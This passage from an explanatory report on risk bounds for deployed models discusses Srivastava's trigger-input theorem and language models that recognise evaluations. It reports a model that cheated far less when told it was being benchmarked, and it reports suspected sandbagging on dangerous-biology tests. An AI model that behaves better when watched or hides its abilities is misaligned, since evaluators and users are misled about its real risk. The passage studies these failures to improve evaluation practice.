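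Thams, Oberst and Sontag write that a low worst-case loss "can build confidence" before deployment, which is reasonable if the search could have found a serious problem. An analyst can test this by picking a group, replacing most of the model's correct predictions for it with wrong ones, and checking how often the search finds the group. In such tests, AFISP found the altered groups about 83% of the time. If a search with that detection rate finds nothing, that is evidence against problems of the same size and kind as those tested, but not against smaller ones or those with unrecorded causes.

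### Failures that tests rarely trigger

Srivastava also proves a limit on what any evaluator can learn from random test cases. Imagine two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one of them is unsafe. Triggers make up a fraction ε of test cases and at least δ of cases in use, and they raise the loss by L. With m test cases, the average error of any estimate of the risk in use is, for at least one of the two models, no less than

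(δ × L/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test cases but half of real uses, and the unsafe model fails on every trigger and nothing else. A test with 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no triggers. In that case the two models give identical results, though the risk in use is 0% for the safe model and 50% for the unsafe one. The formula gives an average error of at least 11.3 percentage points.

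Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. In the numerical example, the trigger inputs have a density ratio of 5,000. A subpopulation with a 40% share has a density ratio of at most 2.5, so triggers can make up at most 2.5 in 10,000 of its inputs and add at most 0.025 points to its risk. The theorem is consistent with worst-subpopulation bounds because it describes settings far outside the sets they cover, so those bounds offer little assurance to the car's owner.

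The result is weaker for evaluators who choose each test case based on earlier answers. In the same example, the guaranteed error is then only about 0.002 points, and the gap is large again only if someone has hidden the triggers cryptographically. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and don't show that ordinary trained models behave this way.

### Models that recognise a test

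A prompt to a language model often contains clues about whether it comes from an evaluator or a real user. If the model behaves better when these clues point to an evaluator, its loss depends on a variable that the dataset doesn't record and that changes as soon as people start using the model. The constant-loss condition then fails even if users give it the same tasks the evaluator did.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment on two Anthropic models. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt opened with an extra sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 7% instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 barely reacted, with 53% instead of 57%. The experiment used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very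 tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the extra sentence, so its rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

Suppose the model recognises 80% of an evaluator's cases as tests and cheats on 7% of those, but on 34% of the rest. The measured rate is 12.4%. If the model never mistakes real users' tasks for tests, it cheats on 34% of them. A bound that lets only the mix of task types shift will not reveal this, because the measured rate is 12.4% for every type. If the evaluator could record which cases the model recognised and include that in S, a share of 20% would give the correct rate of 34%. But if the model recognises every case as a test, unrecognised cases are outside the support and no reweighting can recover the 34%.

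It is difficult to record whether a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a related measure that counts cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI stresses that this captures only what the model writes down. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would look the same on this measure as one that noticed nothing.

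The problem has grown with newer models. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when people were testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, while the two scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests mislead more as models get better at recognising them. The scores don't show whether this is true, because they would be the same if the two models behaved equally well in use or if the newer one behaved worse but recognised more of the tests.

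thezvi also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, citing mixed results from different evaluators. Different tests could produce mixed results without any holding back, so this is weak evidence. But if a model did hide dangerous abilities in tests, the bias would again be towards reassurance.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by taking them from real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also monitors the model for such behaviour whenever outside customers use it with software tools. In September 2026, it added a caveat to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caveat matters especially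 for a bound on a model that may recognise tests, because its measured loss may be low as a result of the testing.

### What to publish with a bound

A hospital can't tell from a figure such as 18.0% alone whether the bound applies to it. For the running example, an adequate statement might look like this:

> The developer tested the model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and found an average error rate of 12.2%. Before seeing any results, the developer chose to let test orders shift, hold age fixed and use a share of 40%. The estimated worst-case error rate is 18.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 21.1%. When the developer also let age shift, the estimate was 21.5% and the limit 25.0%. When anything could shift, they were 30.5% and 34.8%. The model misdiagnosed 30% of old patients who had the blood test. The dataset contained no children, so hospitals should not use the model for them. The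 bound assumes that patients of the same age and test status are as hard to diagnose elsewhere as they were here, which the developer has not been able to check. The bound does not apply to hospitals that use a different blood assay or definition of the disease.

The limits for the two other sets show how much the headline figure depends on the choice of set. If S and F are stated, a buyer can check whether its own mix is covered. The developer should also publish the breaking point, which for a 20% limit is a share of 24%. It should explain how it fitted μ and whether the search could find a planted problem.

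For a language model, the statement should give the share of test cases in which the model showed signs of recognising a test, and report the loss separately for those cases and the rest. If the two losses differ a lot, the loss on the remaining cases is the better guide to performance in actual use, though it may still be too low if the model recognised some of those tests without showing it.

Any such statement also needs an expiry condition. A retrained model needs a new evaluation. If the assay or the rule for ordering tests changes, the hospital should check the bound against its own recent cases.
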